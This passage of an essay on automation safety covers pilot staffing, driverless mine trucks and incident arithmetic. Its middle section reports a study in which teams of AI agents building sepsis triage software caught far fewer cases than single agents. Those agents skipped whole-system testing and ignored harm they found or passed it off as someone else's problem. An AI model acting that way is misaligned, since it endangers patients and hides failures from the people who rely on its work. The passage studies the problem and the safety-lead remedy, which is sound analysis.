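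The proposal also shows how an organization can use up a safety margin. European rules already allow one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes during a two-pilot flight, as a precaution against fatigue. The manufacturers' plan would turn short periods with one pilot at the controls into a standard way to staff long flights.

### Fewer people in danger

The strongest argument for substitution is that a machine can do dangerous work with nobody inside. When lightning struck a driverless truck in Western Australia, a tire exploded and damaged the cab, but nobody was in it. Driverless drills spare operators the dust and vibration, and automated coal-cutting lets two members of an underground crew work from the surface, away from rockfalls and methane. Driving software doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift, although the controllers watching it can.

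Company records suggest the improvement in mines is large. At BHP's Jimblebar iron mine, the rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90 percent over the four years when driverless trucks were introduced. Rio Tinto reports about a tenth as many near misses between vehicles at sites with driverless trucks as at sites with drivers.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues conclude that automation will probably improve safety and health in mining overall. That seems likely, but the figures are weak evidence of how large the improvement will be. The companies that chose to automate also collected the data. Other safety measures may have changed at Jimblebar in the same years, and Rio Tinto's automated sites may differ from its other sites in layout or traffic. Near misses are only a rough guide to deaths, which are too rare to compare at a single mine.

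Extra operating hours can offset a safety gain, since the number of incidents is the rate per hour multiplied by the hours. At the hypothetical mine, the trucks ran 27 percent more hours than before. A 90 percent fall in incidents per hour would therefore cut total incidents by 87 percent, but a 10 percent fall would leave total incidents 14 percent higher. The rate has to fall by at least 21 percent to keep total incidents from rising.

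When automation replaces workers without adding operating hours, any fall in the incident rate reduces total incidents. Whether the mine's extra risk is worthwhile depends on the value of the extra ore and on who bears the danger. People still drive water carts and light vehicles in the pit, and these drivers were involved in the most common kind of incident in Western Australia.

### Who checks the whole system

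Companies are starting to replace teams of people with teams of AI agents, which can also leave nobody responsible for the overall result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, in which every agent ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Nobody could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which put the average cost at $1,445 or more.

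The researchers ran each setup about 30 times. Teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the models tested, so a good result on one task does not mean a team will be safe on others.

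Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts and were less likely to test the finished system. When they did find harm, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as someone else's problem. The departments involved in the Zeebrugge accident had a similar difficulty, since each managed its own part.

Adding a group chat or having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable fix was to have the project manager write a safety document for the whole system and name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the code. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents with all five models. Naming a lead without the document worked less consistently.

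The results come only from Anthropic's models, tested on artificial tasks that forced a choice between safety and cost, and two of the researchers work at Anthropic. The remedy is still plausible beyond these tests because it gives someone both the information to notice a problem and the authority to fix it. A second pilot has both, while a mine controller overseeing 25 trucks may have the authority but not the information.

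### Safeguards for each pattern

Several of these safeguards are useful under both patterns, but the table shows where each matters most.

| Pattern | Where risk builds up | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Untested combinations of conditions | Approve each new combination of speed, weather and hours separately |
| Expansion | Many machines needing help at once | Rehearse a citywide emergency and limit the fleet to what staff can handle |
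| Expansion | Too many machines per supervisor | Let crews help set the limit, as at Northparkes |
| Expansion | Output growing faster than checks | Limit output to what people can check, and physically isolate risky tests |
| Substitution | Lost skills | Schedule practice, or rotate people between the control room and the site |
| Substitution | Nobody to notice or object | Keep a second checker until a replacement proves as good, and name someone who can stop the work |
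| Substitution | Dependence on one supplier | Keep enough staff and equipment to run essential services by hand |

At some automated coal mines, crews rotate between the surface and underground, which keeps up their skills and limits their time at a desk. Further automation would leave fewer underground jobs to rotate through.

Spare staff and unused capacity cost money, so managers under pressure will be tempted to cut them first. Rasmussen therefore recommends making the safety boundary visible to the people working near it and letting them practice there. A visible boundary can also allow more output than a large fixed margin. If the minibus company required 20 meters to spare at all times, the bus with the new sensors could travel at 58 km/h on dry roads but only 42 km/h on wet ones. A company that could not tell how wet the road was would have to limit the bus to 42 km/h all the time.

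On the night route, the company mainly has to watch the weather and the number of buses per supervisor. When it moves the software to the day routes, it should find out, before it lets the day drivers go, how many passengers it could still carry if every driverless bus stopped on the same morning.
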